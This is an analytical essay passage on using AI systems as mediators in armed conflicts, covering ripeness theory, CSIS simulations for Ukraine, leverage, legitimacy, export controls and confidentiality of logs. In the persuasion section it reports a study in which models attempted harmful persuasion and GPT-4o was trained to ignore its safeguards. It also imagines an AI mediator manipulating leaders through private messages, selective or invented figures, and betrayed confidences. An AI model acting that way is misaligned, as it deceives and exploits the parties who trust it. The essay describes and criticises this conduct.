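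For now, this is too weak a case for building a system that deliberately lets a war happen. A milder penalty, such as suspending the talks for a month, would be much easier to defend, though a weak party might decide that a good bluff is worth a month's delay. Leaving is easier to justify when one side is using the talks to regroup its forces, because the mediator then isn't giving up an agreement that both sides would sign.

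### Withholding and deceiving

A mediator can keep secrets and still be honest. When the mediator in the example proposes an equal split to a strong party with a weak opponent, it withholds the opponent's weakness but says nothing false. The strong party knows the plan, so it knows that the opponent is weak in 5 out of 12 such cases. Telling it that the opponent was strong would be deception, because the party would then believe something untrue. The lie would also ruin the mediator's plan, since a strong party that suspected such lies would stop treating an equal split as evidence.

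Literally true statements can also deceive. Suppose a rebel commander tells an AI mediator, "We can fight for another year if our neighbour keeps the border open, but we expect it to close next month." If the mediator tells the government only that the rebels say they can fight for another year, it has changed the message by leaving out the condition. It could instead keep the whole statement confidential, or ask the commander which parts it may pass on and check that what remains isn't misleading.

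Refusing to answer can also give a secret away. Suppose the government asks whether the rebels are short of ammunition. If the mediator says no when that is true and declines to comment otherwise, the government will soon learn that "no comment" means yes. The mediator has to decline every time, including when an honest answer would calm everyone down. Software could follow that rule more consistently than a tired envoy, unless its developers had trained it to be as helpful as possible to whoever is asking.

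## When parties are ready to settle and what leverage adds

A mediator can be fair, honest and discreet and still fail because both sides would rather go on fighting. Zartman has argued since the 1980s that timing explains many of these failures. The ideas that end a war have often been available for years, and the parties adopt them only after their other plans have failed. If so, an AI mediator that drafts excellent terms before the parties are ready to settle will achieve little.

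### A painful deadlock and a way out

In *Ripeness*, Zartman (2000) calls a conflict ripe for negotiation when both sides perceive a mutually hurting stalemate and a way out. The stalemate is a deadlock that hurts both sides, though not always equally, and that neither can escape by fighting harder. Seeing a way out means believing that a negotiated solution exists and that the opponent is also willing to look for it, even if nobody yet knows what it is. Zartman argues that serious negotiations can't start without both perceptions. Even when both are present, talks may fail or never begin.

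Whether parties are ready to settle depends more on how they see their situation than on the military facts. If a government whose army is losing still expects to win next spring, the conflict isn't ripe for settlement. In South Africa, the white government and its opponents negotiated from 1990 mainly because both feared a future catastrophe, not because of the casualties they had already suffered.

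El Salvador fits the theory well. In November 1989 the FMLN guerrillas launched the largest offensive of the civil war and entered the capital, but the population didn't rise up and the government didn't fall. Álvaro de Soto, who mediated for the UN, wrote that the offensive showed the guerrillas they could not start an uprising, and showed the right and the country's elites that the army could not protect them, let alone win. Talks followed in 1990, and the two sides signed a peace agreement in January 1992.

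The Madrid conference of 1991, which brought Israel together with Arab and Palestinian delegations, is an exception to the idea that a painful stalemate brings parties to talks. Zartman accepts that the possible gains from talks seem to have attracted these parties instead. He calls this a mutually enticing opportunity and knows of few other examples.

Pain can also make a party more determined to resist. During the Iran hostage crisis, American leaders expected pressure to make Iran negotiate, but many Iranians saw it as proof that they were right to resist. Zartman cites research suggesting that talks were impossible while the United States seemed to be coercing Iran. The hostages' falling political value inside Iran may have mattered more than any change in American tactics.

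### Recognising a ripe moment in time

De Soto published his account in 1999, when he already knew that the talks had succeeded. Critics of ripeness theory complain that people recognise ripe moments only afterwards, by whether the talks succeeded, so no result could count against the theory.

Zartman replies that researchers can identify ripeness without knowing how the talks ended, by looking at casualty figures, leaders' expressions of pain, and remarks about whether the other side can be trusted to deal. A moment can be ripe even if nobody uses it. This answers the charge of circularity, but Zartman concedes that the theory can't forecast when a ripe moment will come, or when pain will stop producing defiance.

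O'Kane (2006), in *When Can Conflicts Be Resolved?*, uses Northern Ireland to argue that ripeness theory can't predict when a conflict is ripe, because both the theory and the information it requires are too subjective. Connolly and Doyle (2018) reply that a refined version explains why the Good Friday Agreement of 1998 did relatively well and why earlier agreements failed. Both arguments may be right, since a theory can explain past outcomes without being able to predict new ones. A fair test would record predictions about current conflicts and count how many came true.

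Pruitt (2005), in *Whither Ripeness Theory?*, proposes looking at each side separately. In this "readiness theory", a party's readiness depends on its motivation to end the conflict and its optimism that negotiation will work, both matters of degree. Suppose a government is desperate for peace but expects the rebels to cheat, while the rebels expect a good deal but are in no hurry. Under ripeness theory this conflict is simply unripe, but under readiness theory a mediator can try to reassure the government and give the rebels a reason to hurry. Pruitt argues that this version fits more historical cases and also helps explain concessions and compliance. Readiness theory doesn't fully solve the hindsight problem, because leaders hide their motivation and optimism too.

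### Looking for readiness with AI

Many of these signs appear in leaders' speeches, interviews and budgets, where LLMs could search for them. *Timing Mediation Initiatives*, a handbook from the United States Institute of Peace, sets out five steps for judging whether a conflict is ripe for mediation. A system could repeat similar steps every day for every war and alert a mediator when leaders stop promising victory.

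Even an accurate system would raise many false alarms, because ripe moments are rare. Suppose 20 out of 1,000 months of conflict are ripe, and the system flags 90 per cent of the ripe months and 10 per cent of the others. It would flag 18 ripe months and 98 unripe ones, so fewer than one in six alarms would be right. That is accurate enough to justify a discreet phone call, but not a summit. Chester Crocker, the American diplomat who mediated over Angola and Namibia for much of the 1980s, advised mediators to stay in touch with the parties while waiting for a conflict to ripen. A few unnecessary calls would do little harm to a mediator who was already in regular contact.

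Training the system would bring back the problem of hindsight. Developers would need examples of ripe moments, and the easiest to find are those that led to a settlement. A system trained on these would learn to predict settlements instead of readiness, and would classify missed opportunities as unripe.

Information about a side's readiness to settle is also dangerous, because a general who learned that the enemy's leaders were losing the will to fight might attack instead of negotiating. Mathen and Sharma warn that powerful actors may use AI tools in peace processes to serve their own interests, and a tool that detects readiness would be easy to misuse this way. A mediator would have to hide its estimate of each side's readiness from the other, at least until both seemed ready.

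### Simulated agreements for Ukraine

A side that is tired of war may still see no way out, and AI could help by showing what an agreement might contain. CSIS has tried this for the war between Russia and Ukraine.

In CSIS's *Machine Learning Meets War Termination* (2025), an LLM drafted settlements for the war in Ukraine using the texts of 333 peace agreements from 1989 to 2018 and 79 news articles about possible talks. The minimal draft had a ceasefire and a Russian withdrawal but no security guarantees. A moderate one added a buffer zone, monitors and Ukrainian neutrality. The most comprehensive included a mutual defence pact between Ukraine and Russia, which is odd because Ukraine fears another Russian invasion. When the researchers asked for terms closer to Ukraine's interests, the LLM kept Ukraine non-aligned but let it join NATO later, and CSIS noted that these terms were hard to reconcile.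 CSIS also found that AI drafts lacked detail on monitoring, verification and guarantees.

CSIS's *Strategic Headwinds* describes a more structured tool, the *Ukraine-Russia Peace Agreement Simulator*. Users build a draft agreement from 20 provisions on territory, security, economics and justice. For example, Ukraine can join NATO or give up trying to, and frozen Russian assets can go back to Russia or pay for rebuilding Ukraine. CSIS surveyed policy specialists and people close to the negotiations about how Ukraine, Russia, the United States and Europe would see each provision. One score from 0 to 10 measures how well a provision serves a party's interests, and another measures how willing the party is to bargain over it. A statistical model adjusts for differences among the experts.

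As the user adds provisions, a chart shows each party's satisfaction with the draft and the level below which CSIS expects that party to abandon the talks. That level reflects what the party could get without an agreement. If a draft falls short, the user can ask the simulator to highlight more promising provisions.

This is a useful way to look for trades, but the experts scored provisions individually, and the value of one often depends on another. Ukraine might accept giving up on joining NATO if Western states signed binding defence agreements, but not if the deal also limited its army. The scores are also only experts' estimates of what each government wants. Kyiv can't tell from a promising draft whether Moscow is willing to negotiate on that basis, which is half of what Zartman means by a way out.

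CSIS seems to have published no test of the scores against terms that the governments have accepted or refused. CSIS's *What Could a Trump Peace Plan in Ukraine Look Like?* (2025) does compare the experts with an LLM. GPT-4o-mini answered every survey question 1,000 times as each national leader, and CSIS averaged the answers. Like the experts, the LLM ruled out early NATO membership for Ukraine and formal recognition of Russia's conquests. But it rated Moscow as much less flexible about Ukraine's rearmament than the experts did, and treated the release of frozen Russian assets as off limits instead of as something to trade.

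Agreement between the experts and the LLM is weak evidence that either is right, because the LLM worked largely from news reports that the experts could also read. Asking the LLM 1,000 times averages out random variation, but doesn't correct a mistake it makes every time. The results may also depend on how CSIS framed the survey. Here, the LLM treated Western access to Ukraine's resources as close to a red line. In CSIS's *Will Trump's Peace Plan for Ukraine Succeed?*, an LLM acting as judge assessed Western investment in those resources very positively. Both findings could be right if only Moscow objected, but a negotiator who read only one report could easily misjudge a mining deal.

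CSIS recommends using such scenarios to find positions that serve American, Ukrainian and European interests, which is advice to one side of the war. A mediator could use the same design if both governments supplied or approved the scores, though each would have reason to overstate the minimum it would accept.

### When talks are cheap

Parties also enter talks to gain time. Zartman says their reasons include resting, rearming, and satisfying outsiders who want to see negotiations. According to CSIS, Russia has often used ceasefires to position its forces, and Kyiv accuses it of violating 25 ceasefire agreements since 2014.

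Because human mediators are scarce, their time is harder to waste than an AI's. Marrack Goulding, a senior UN official, advised in 1997 that the UN should mediate only where its limited resources were likely to bring a good return. An envoy who is needed elsewhere can credibly threaten to leave. An AI mediator could be available in every conflict, at any hour, for years, so a government could easily prolong the talks while assuring critics that negotiations were under way.

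Peace talks can do harm even when both sides want them to work. *Dispute Resolution Institutions and Strategic Militarization* (Meirowitz, Morelli and colleagues, 2019) extends the model in which a mediator blurs what strong and weak parties tell it. Here, each side first decides in secret whether to pay for the arms that would make it strong. Fear of a ruinous war discourages arming, so talks that make war less likely can make arming more attractive.

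The earlier example, with 100 points at stake and half of all parties strong, shows how this works. Suppose that, without talks, each side simply states a demand, and war follows if the demands add up to more than 100. Strong parties demand 64 and weak ones 36, so war comes only when both are strong. These are the average payoffs before the cost of arms:

| Arrangement | Strong party | Weak party | Advantage of being strong | Risk of war |
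|---|---|---|---|---|
| No talks | 52.0 | 43.0 | 9.0 | 25% |
| Direct talks | 52.9 | 43.0 | 9.9 | 21% |
| Mediator who blurs and sometimes quits | 52.0 | 45.1 | 6.9 | 14% |

Direct talks help only the strong, because they sometimes let two strong parties avoid a war. The mediator helps the weak, who sometimes get an equal split with a strong opponent. If arms cost 9 points, direct talks would tempt more parties to buy them, while mediation would tempt fewer.

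These figures show only the temptation to arm when half the parties are armed. Meirowitz and colleagues worked out how much the parties would arm. Unless arms are very cheap or very expensive, direct talks increase arming so much that war becomes more common than with no talks. Mediation avoids this and keeps arming as low as possible for a mediator with no money or secret information of its own. It does so even though the mediator arrives after the parties have armed and is trying only to settle the current dispute.

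An AI that hosted friendly talks and never gave up would not discourage arming, because the mediator's plan depends on its willingness to quit. Students who tried such a plan in the laboratory also didn't respond as the theory predicts, so mediation is not a reliable way to discourage arming. The warning about direct talks is more robust because it depends mainly on governments considering the risk of war before they buy arms.

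### Where leverage comes from

A mediator with leverage can try to create a ripe moment instead of waiting for one. Zartman (2008), in *Bias, Prenegotiation and Leverage in Mediation*, argues that leverage is scarce and mostly takes the form of persuasion. It depends above all on how badly the parties need an agreement, and so on how attractive their alternatives are. By this account, a mediator gains leverage as a conflict ripens.

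Zartman and Touval treat mediation as part of power politics, and in later work they distinguished five kinds of leverage:

| Kind of leverage | Example | What an AI mediator could do alone |
|---|---|---|
| Persuading a party that settling is better than fighting | In 1995 the American envoy Richard Holbrooke told Bosnia's president that more war would gamble with his nation's future | Make the argument |
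| Getting each side to offer something the other wants | Crocker linked Cuba's withdrawal from Angola to South Africa's withdrawal from Namibia | Propose the trade |
| Threatening to end the mediation | Kofi Annan suspended the Kenyan talks in 2008 | Stop, if its sponsors allow it |
| Limiting a party's other options | NATO bombed Bosnian Serb forces in 1995 | Nothing |
| Adding rewards to a deal | Henry Kissinger offered American aid as part of the 1975 Sinai agreement | Nothing |

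Rewards and threats may persuade the parties to sign without convincing them that the deal will last. Hörner and colleagues showed that the power to enforce a settlement can be unnecessary when private information is the only obstacle. That power may be needed when the parties fear a broken promise, which CSIS gives as the main reason peace deals fail. An outside state can reduce this fear by stationing troops, promising to defend the victim of an attack, or threatening to cut off aid to whoever breaks the deal. CSIS's experts considered guarantees critical for Ukraine but expected Russia to resist them.

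Guarantees can also reduce the pressure to settle. Greig and Diehl describe opposing views of whether a ceasefire with peacekeepers helps negotiations. It may calm people enough to negotiate, or it may make the deadlock comfortable enough that nobody needs to. UN peacekeepers have been in Cyprus since 1964, and the island is still divided.

### Agreements that pressure brings

Kyle Beardsley, who led the comparison of mediation styles in international crises, later studied how long the resulting peace lasted. He found that mediation made renewed conflict less likely at first but more likely in the long run, especially where the mediator had used leverage. He argues that threats and rewards make an agreement attractive only while the mediator maintains them. Suppose a party values an agreement at 50 and fighting at 60. It will sign if the mediator adds aid worth 20, but it will prefer to fight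 once the aid ends.

Peace Science Digest summarises a study by Lindsay Reid with similar findings. Mediators with material power were more likely to get an initial agreement, but it tended not to last. Mediators who relied on their credibility might need more time, but their agreements lasted longer. In both studies, powerful mediators may have taken on the conflicts least likely to stay settled, which would make pressure look more harmful than it is.

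Zartman's theory suggests that a painful stalemate can push parties into talks, but that they need something attractive in the agreement to stay in them. The 1994 ceasefire in Nagorno-Karabakh suspended a war between Armenians and Azerbaijanis without settling who should have the territory. Azerbaijan grew stronger, and full-scale war returned in 2020.

An AI mediator would have no material power of its own, so it is mildly encouraging that agreements reached through credibility are durable. But the credible mediators in these studies were people and institutions that the parties already knew, and an AI system would have to earn the same credibility.

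### A computer that makes threats

In *Cultural contingencies of mediation*, Salmon, Gelfand and colleagues (2013) tested what happens when a computer mediator applies pressure. They paired 55 students in the United States with 55 in Turkey. Each pair played neighbours in an apartment building and had 28 minutes on a video call to settle five disputes, over noise, rubbish, parking, a patio and a basketball court. Some pairs had no mediator, some had one that only proposed terms, and some had one that could also punish the negotiators. A program played both mediators, but the researchers told the students that an experienced mediator was helping them. They excluded two pairs that suspected the truth, which left 53.

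The program posed as the building's manager. In the pressure condition, it could warn students who made no offers, made very one-sided ones or rejected good ones. The penalties were probation, a report to the student's workplace and a recommendation to evict, which deducted 60, 90 and 120 points respectively. The program threatened eight pairs and punished only one.

On average, neither kind of mediator improved the agreements, but pressure seemed to help difficult pairs and hurt easy ones. Salmon and colleagues scored each agreement from 0 to 1,000, with higher scores for pairs that missed fewer ways to make someone better off without making anyone worse off. Under the mediator that applied pressure, agreements scored about 170 points lower for each additional point of trust between the students on a seven-point scale. Pairs who wanted a mediator less also did better under pressure. The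 results for willingness to concede and interest in other cultures pointed the same way, but could more easily be due to chance.

With only about 18 pairs in each group, the study could reliably detect only large effects, so the pattern needs to be replicated. Still, it makes sense that threats would annoy people who already want to cooperate. A mediator in peace talks might do best to save pressure for parties who resist, but those parties would also be the quickest to ask whether the software could carry out its threats. In the experiment it could, because the researchers had given it power over the students' points.

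### Monitoring and a sponsor's money

The most practical leverage for an AI system may be the ability to notice cheating. Software can compare satellite images, listen for explosions and read thousands of local reports, and it doesn't have to drive to the front. Whether this deters anyone depends on what happens after a violation:

expected penalty = chance of detection × chance that someone responds × size of the penalty

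Suppose a government would gain 20 points by breaking a ceasefire and lose 100 if its donors responded fully. If monitors detect half of all violations and the donors respond to a quarter of those, the expected penalty is 12.5 points, less than the gain from cheating. If AI raises detection to 95 per cent, the expected penalty rises to almost 24, more than the gain. But if the donors respond to only a tenth of detected violations, the expected penalty is 9.5 even at the higher detection rate.

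In eastern Ukraine, monitors from the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe used drones and cameras to record more than 400,000 ceasefire violations in 2017 alone. The fighting continued because neither side expected to face serious consequences for the violations.

CSIS reports that most ceasefires have small failures within ten days, while larger ones tend to come 65 to 193 days in. Outside monitors tend to reduce large-scale violence but not minor clashes. An AI system that publicized every minor violation could give each side daily reasons to resume the war. It could instead report small incidents privately to both commanders and make only serious or repeated ones public. It would also have to distinguish an attack from an accident or a staged provocation, which is harder than detecting an explosion.

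A sponsor could also back an AI mediator with money or threats. For example, donors might agree in advance to release reconstruction funds whenever the system confirmed that both sides had withdrawn from a town. This would make the reward more predictable than a diplomat's promise, but the money would still belong to the donors. If they could stop a payment for their own reasons, the parties would bargain with the donors and use the software only to pass messages.

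### Persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion is the only strong form of leverage an AI mediator could have without a sponsor. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 LLMs with almost 77,000 people in Britain on 707 political issues. Further training for persuasion made the models up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and better instructions made them up to 27 per cent more persuasive. Much of their persuasiveness came from quickly producing large amounts of relevant information. The methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

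Lin and colleagues, in *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (2025), tested chatbots that argued for candidates in national elections. In the United States, a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, chatbots moved opposing voters by about 10 points.

These are large effects for political persuasion, but the people in the experiments had no delegation to consult and gave up nothing by changing their minds. A foreign minister usually cannot change a government's position alone, and has advisers who will look for gaps in the argument. An AI mediator might have more influence in private preparation, where it could spend many hours with one leader.

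Developers can't assume that a model will refuse to persuade people of harmful things. In *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) asked models to persuade simulated users on 600 topics, from harmless opinions to terrorism. Even Claude 4 Opus, one of the more cautious models, tried in about 30 per cent of cases on the most ethically fraught topics. GPT-4o refused 10 to 40 per cent of the clearly harmful requests, but almost none after the researchers trained it to ignore its safeguards. The test measured only whether models tried to persuade, not whether they succeeded, and newer models may behave better. After learning of the results, Google made a later version of Gemini 2.5 more than 50 percentage points less likely to try on extreme topics. But a sponsor that could retrain an AI mediator could also train it to ignore its safeguards.

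The theory of ripeness makes this problem worse, because a stalemate exists once the parties believe they are in one. Zartman says this is true "no matter how flimsy the 'evidence'", and he encourages mediators to cultivate the perception. An AI mediator could do so honestly by showing accurate figures for casualties, ammunition and recruitment to a general. It could also show only the discouraging figures, or invent some. Either approach might persuade the general to negotiate, but an agreement reached through deception would depend on a false belief about the war and might collapse when the general discovered the truth.

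Persuasion becomes manipulation when it works by deceiving people or exploiting a weakness in their judgement. Truthfully telling a government that its artillery shells will run out in March gives it a reason it can check. Waiting to present the same forecast until its negotiators are exhausted exploits their weakened judgement. A mediator can ask whether an argument would still work if the party knew exactly how and why the mediator had chosen it, a test that flattery and false deadlines usually fail.

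Human mediators also appeal to emotion. On the last day at Camp David, when the talks seemed about to fail over Jerusalem, Carter brought Begin a signed photograph for each of his grandchildren, with the child's name on it. Begin was visibly moved, and the two men talked about their grandchildren and war. Begin accepted a compromise soon afterwards. Carter's gesture was open and reminded Begin of something he cared about, so most people would probably not call it manipulation.

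It would be much harder to defend an AI mediator that searched a leader's private messages for a dead son's name, tested twenty ways of mentioning him and used the most effective. The leader could not see how it had chosen its words, and it might be doing the same to the other side. Each side would also have told the mediator its fears in confidential sessions, to reach better terms. Using those fears to wear either side down would betray that confidence even if everything the mediator said were true.

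## Who authorises the mediator and who controls it

Before confiding in an AI mediator, a leader will want to know who appointed it and who else can read the conversation. Human mediators also have to explain who sent them. They need legitimacy, meaning that the parties and their publics accept their right to mediate.

A mediator needs at least the parties' consent, but a party may consent only because a powerful ally insists. A mediator can also have a mandate from a respected body, which for African conflicts is usually the UN Security Council, the African Union or a subregional organisation. Kujenga Amani's *Study on African mediation highlights the significance of the mandate* (2018) explains that a mandate gives a mediator legitimacy, authority and leverage, along with instructions and limits. The five Western states that drafted the plan for Namibia had business interests in South Africa,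 so African governments had reason to suspect them. Once the Security Council adopted the plan, those governments could defend it as UN policy.

Mediators also gain legitimacy from values they share with the parties, from their past conduct, and from including the people who will have to live with the agreement. *When Mediators Need Machines (and Vice Versa)* (Hirblinger, 2022) notes that inclusive peace processes produce more durable results.

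### African mediators in African wars

The best evidence that legitimacy can matter more than resources comes from civil wars in Africa. *African Solutions to African Challenges* (Duursma, 2020) compares African and non-African mediators using data on every mediation effort on the continent from 1960 to 2017. African mediators were far more likely to secure a negotiated settlement, and their settlements were more likely to last, even though many scholars had expected them to do badly because they had little money or military power.

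Duursma's *African Mediators Outperform Their Non-African Counterparts* (2020) attributes African mediators' greater success to African governments' strong belief that Africans should mediate African wars. A mediator whom the parties regard as legitimate can keep looking for terms after a refusal and press them to comply with what they sign. The paper gives the example of Sudan's president, Omar al-Bashir, who accepted mediation by the regional body IGAD in 1994 although he had vowed to destroy the southern rebels. He said Africans were "no longer in need of a foreign guardian". Both sides had tactical reasons to stay away from the talks, but pressure from other African governments kept them coming. They reached a settlement only in 2005, and American pressure helped.

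African mediators may do better for reasons other than legitimacy. They often know the region well, and they may enter wars that are easier to settle. But Duursma also found that they were especially effective with parties strongly committed to the idea of African solutions. Legitimacy explains this finding better than local knowledge does, since local knowledge should help regardless of what the parties believe.

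Outside power can still help a mediator who has legitimacy. Duursma credits Kofi Annan's success in Kenya in 2008 to his standing, because Annan could neither promise aid nor threaten sanctions. However, the American secretary of state flew to Nairobi during the talks to press both sides for a deal. In another article, Duursma finds that outside leverage makes success more likely when African mediators coordinate it, but tends to displace their efforts when they don't.

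African mediators can also appeal to a shared history. In January 2011, five days before southern Sudan's referendum on independence, Thabo Mbeki told a crowd in Juba that his team had come "not as foreigners, but as fellow Africans". An AI system could not truthfully claim to share anyone's history, and al-Bashir's remark about foreign guardians would be easy to repeat about software from California. An African Union envoy who used the system could lend it some legitimacy, but would lose some of their own if it failed.

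### Appointing a machine

Two parties could agree to name an AI system as their mediator, or the Security Council could recommend one. Consent would be harder to define than for a human mediator, who will be much the same next month, because a company can change or withdraw a model. Past conduct is also a weaker guide, because a new version may behave differently, as Claude Mythos 5.1 did. A mandate would therefore have to specify the version, its tasks and who may change the model, and expire unless the parties renewed it.

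The AI mediator's mandate would also have to settle who answers for mistakes. Suppose the army tells the system that it will leave a village on Thursday, but the system tells the rebels it will leave on Tuesday, and eleven people die in the resulting clash. The developer may point to a contract that excludes liability. The host may say that it only ran the software, and the envoy may say that nobody could check every message. Hirblinger describes power in such systems as spread among programmers, support staff, mediators and the people who supply data. Blame would spread just as widely, which would protect those involved but make it harder for the families of the dead to hold anyone responsible.

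A UN envoy can resign in disgrace or be dismissed by the secretary-general, but deleting an AI mediator punishes nobody. The parties would therefore need a named person who accepted responsibility for every message it sent, including those that person had never read.

### Defending the deal at home

Leaders often find it easier to concede to a mediator than to an enemy, because their publics judge proposals partly by who made them. In 2002 the psychologist Ifat Maoz and colleagues reported that Israeli Jews liked an Israeli government peace plan less when they thought Palestinians had written it. Attributing a draft to an AI mediator might avoid that reaction, but a rival politician would ask who had built the AI and why it should decide where the border runs.

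No published experiment seems to have tested how people in a conflict react to a peace proposal labelled as coming from an AI. The closest evidence comes from studies in which researchers changed only the label on a task or message.

*Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2025) reports a German survey in which 1,850 people read about tasks involved in running a public discussion, such as summarising arguments or checking facts. Each person saw three tasks randomly assigned to AI and three to humans. People were less interested in taking part when AI did the task, and they expected the discussion to be worse. Those who saw AI as beneficial to society, or attributed human qualities to it, were less put off. If one community in a conflict distrusted AI more than the other, fewer of its members might join an AI-run consultation, and the results would under-represent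 that community.

*AI-Powered Discussion Facilitation* describes a similar test with heated arguments. Participants read conversations written by an LLM, each followed by a message from a facilitator labelled "AI" or "human". The wording was the same under both labels, but people rated the AI lower on warmth and competence. People who had been exposed to the AI facilitator were much less averse to it. But wider familiarity may not have the same effect. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) reports that people had become less willing to accept AI decisions in areas such as lending, hiring and the release of prisoners.

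What people say about AI can differ from how they respond to it. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* describes a 2025 experiment with 2,611 people, some of whom talked in small groups with a bot that introduced missing arguments. The bot broadened the discussion even when it was labelled as AI. *Slapping an AI-generated label on political messages* (Hedrih, 2026) reports on another experiment, in which policy messages moved the opinions of more than 1,500 Americans by almost 10 percentage points on average. Labelling the author as an AI or a human expert did not change the effect, although most people believed the label.

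The label therefore seems to reduce approval more than influence. An AI mediator might calm an argument or suggest a trade even among people who dislike having it there. But legitimacy depends on approval, so a leader could accept a good idea from an AI system and still be unable to admit where it came from. The students' trust in the AI in Bergen and Kraus's roommate study doesn't settle the matter, because the system did not volunteer that it was an AI.

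Some groups may prefer an AI mediator to a human one. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) describes a study by Kim and Peng in which Americans generally preferred human judges to AI ones, but racial and ethnic minorities approved of AI judges more than the majority did, possibly because people who expect unfair treatment from human officials have less to lose from replacing them. A minority that sees every available envoy as the government's friend might prefer software for the same reason. People may also resist AI mediators less than AI judges, because the parties can refuse what a mediator proposes.

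Leaders also have to persuade people who lose from a settlement. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, 2026) tested a system in which an AI interviewer collected people's personal experiences of policy issues and a display showed them alongside predicted support for each policy. In an experiment with 181 people, those who explored the display trusted the process more and saw it as more legitimate, even though the decisions went against their stated preferences. The gain may have come from hearing other people, with the AI only collecting their stories. A leader could probably defend a deal more easily by showing that displaced families had shaped it than by saying that a model had recommended it.

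### What the mediator gets to know

An AI system can have a great deal of influence even when a human holds the mandate, by helping to determine what the mediator knows. Mediators used to know things about each side that few others knew. Hirblinger argues that social media and mass consultations now produce more information than a mediation team can read, so mediators depend on machines to sort it.

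In one project for the UN envoy to Yemen, data scientists used language software to analyse notes from meetings with the parties. The mediation team chose the main topics, and the software estimated how far apart the parties were on each. The estimate depended on one linguistic definition of a position. Two delegations might use almost the same words about "security" and want opposite things. Hirblinger also warns that analysts may focus on what software can easily detect, such as the emotional tone of posts, and miss what leaders tell each other in private.

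Past data can also narrow a mediator's view. Few people collected statistics on women in war before the Security Council adopted its resolution on women, peace and security in 2000. An AI system trained on the records available in 1988 would have had little data on how war affected women, though the effects were just as real. Similarly, a system that recommends power-sharing terms based on past agreements will tend to miss arrangements that nobody has tried.

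Hirblinger's article sets out a research agenda and doesn't test these effects. It also predates today's LLMs, which handle dialects and unstructured notes better but may make the problem harder to notice. The Yemen team had to choose its topics and could argue about them, whereas an LLM can summarise the same notes without anyone choosing topics. An envoy may therefore not realise that the summary has left one out.

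Hirblinger proposes that the parties help design and use the system, or at least be able to retrace its steps. The Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders did some of this when representatives of all sides revised the LLM's statements. Taking part requires skill, and Dialogue Action recommends assessing whether the parties have enough before introducing such tools. An armed movement may lack the engineers a government can employ, and would then have to trust whoever explains the software to it.

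### A letter from Washington

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar non-US nationals from Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic's most advanced models. The ban even covered foreign employees of American companies, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). In response, Anthropic suspended access for everyone a day later.

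According to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce eased its block on Anthropic's Mythos but major questions remain*, the department allowed a list of organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. Anthropic restored both models on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) treats the episode as part of a de facto licensing system. An earlier Lawfare article notes that the government had never before enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model. The legality of such restrictions is disputed, but a delegation that lost access to its AI mediator during talks could not wait for a court to rule.

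The dispute was about the models' hacking abilities, not diplomacy. Still, if American and Iranian officials had been using one of these models as a mediator, they would have lost it for more than two weeks. Washington could also threaten such a cut-off, which would give it leverage that Iran had never agreed to. A technology industry source told Axios (*Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026) that foreign customers would hesitate to commit to American AI if they thought Washington could disable it. A government hostile to the United States has more at stake than a customer. Taiwan would have the same reason to refuse a model under Beijing's control, and Ukraine to refuse a Russian one.

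US law may also make it harder for an armed movement to use an American company's model in peace talks. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the US Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving expert advice to groups that the government lists as terrorist, even advice on resolving disputes peacefully. A company that knowingly let such a group use its model in talks might therefore risk prosecution.

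### Records of confidential talks

A human mediator can work without notes or destroy them afterwards, but an AI service may keep a log of every conversation, including the lowest offer each side would accept. Staff at the company that runs the service might be able to read the log, and the company's government might demand it.

Courts can also demand the mediator's logs. In May 2025 a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, because news organisations suing the company over copyright wanted them as evidence. The order exempted some business customers, and the duty to keep new conversations ended that September. Even so, a delegation could reasonably doubt a company's promise to delete what the delegation had told the mediator in confidence. Some people would also have a strong moral claim to the logs, such as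 families looking for proof that a commander had ordered a massacre. But a commander who expected the logs to reach a court would tell the mediator very little.

Spies would try to obtain a mediator's confidential information without a court order. Hirblinger reports that officials removed all non-essential equipment from a room in Geneva used for the Iran nuclear talks, to prevent leaks. In 2015 the security company Kaspersky reported finding sophisticated spyware at venues linked to those talks. An AI mediator would be an even better target than those venues, because one intrusion could reveal both sides' secrets.

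Keeping no logs would protect the parties, but it would make mistakes impossible to trace. In the village case, nobody could establish whether the army, the system or the rebels had got the day wrong. The host could encrypt the logs and give each side half of the key, so that the two sides could open them only together. But the side at fault could refuse to use its half. A judge or retired diplomat whom both sides trusted could hold a spare key, though that person would become another target.

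### Who should run the system

Atalan and colleagues recommend that non-governmental organisations, international bodies and foreign ministries form partnerships to adopt AI securely. Such partnerships would have to choose among several arrangements, all of which have costs:

| Arrangement | Who could shut it down | Who could read both sides' secrets | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company runs its own model | The company or its government | The company, and whoever can compel or hack it | The parties depend on a foreign firm |
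| A neutral host runs an open-weight model | The host or its government | The host, and whoever can compel or hack it | Computers, skilled staff and often a weaker model |
| The parties own the system jointly | Either party, if both must approve its use | Nobody acting alone, if they divide the keys | Deadlock |
| Each party has its own system, with a human between them | Each party can stop only its own | Only the human, if both sides confide | No system can look for trades using both sides' priorities |
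| A human mediator answers for the output | Depends on who runs the system | The mediator and whoever runs the system | Slow work, and a limit on how much AI can do |

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model's trained parameters. Once a host has a copy, the developer can't switch it off remotely. But the host can't easily remove what the model learned in training, including any biases like those Abboud and colleagues found in such models. A neutral host may also stop looking neutral. After Switzerland adopted the European Union's sanctions on Russia in 2022, Russia refused to let it represent Ukraine's interests in Moscow. The UN might be a better host, since a 1946 convention makes its archives inviolable, but members of the Security Council would still try to influence it.

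Joint ownership prevents either side from secretly changing the system. But if every change needs both signatures, a party that wants to delay the talks can block a security update. A government may also refuse to sign a contract with a movement it calls criminal, because signing would recognise the movement as an equal.

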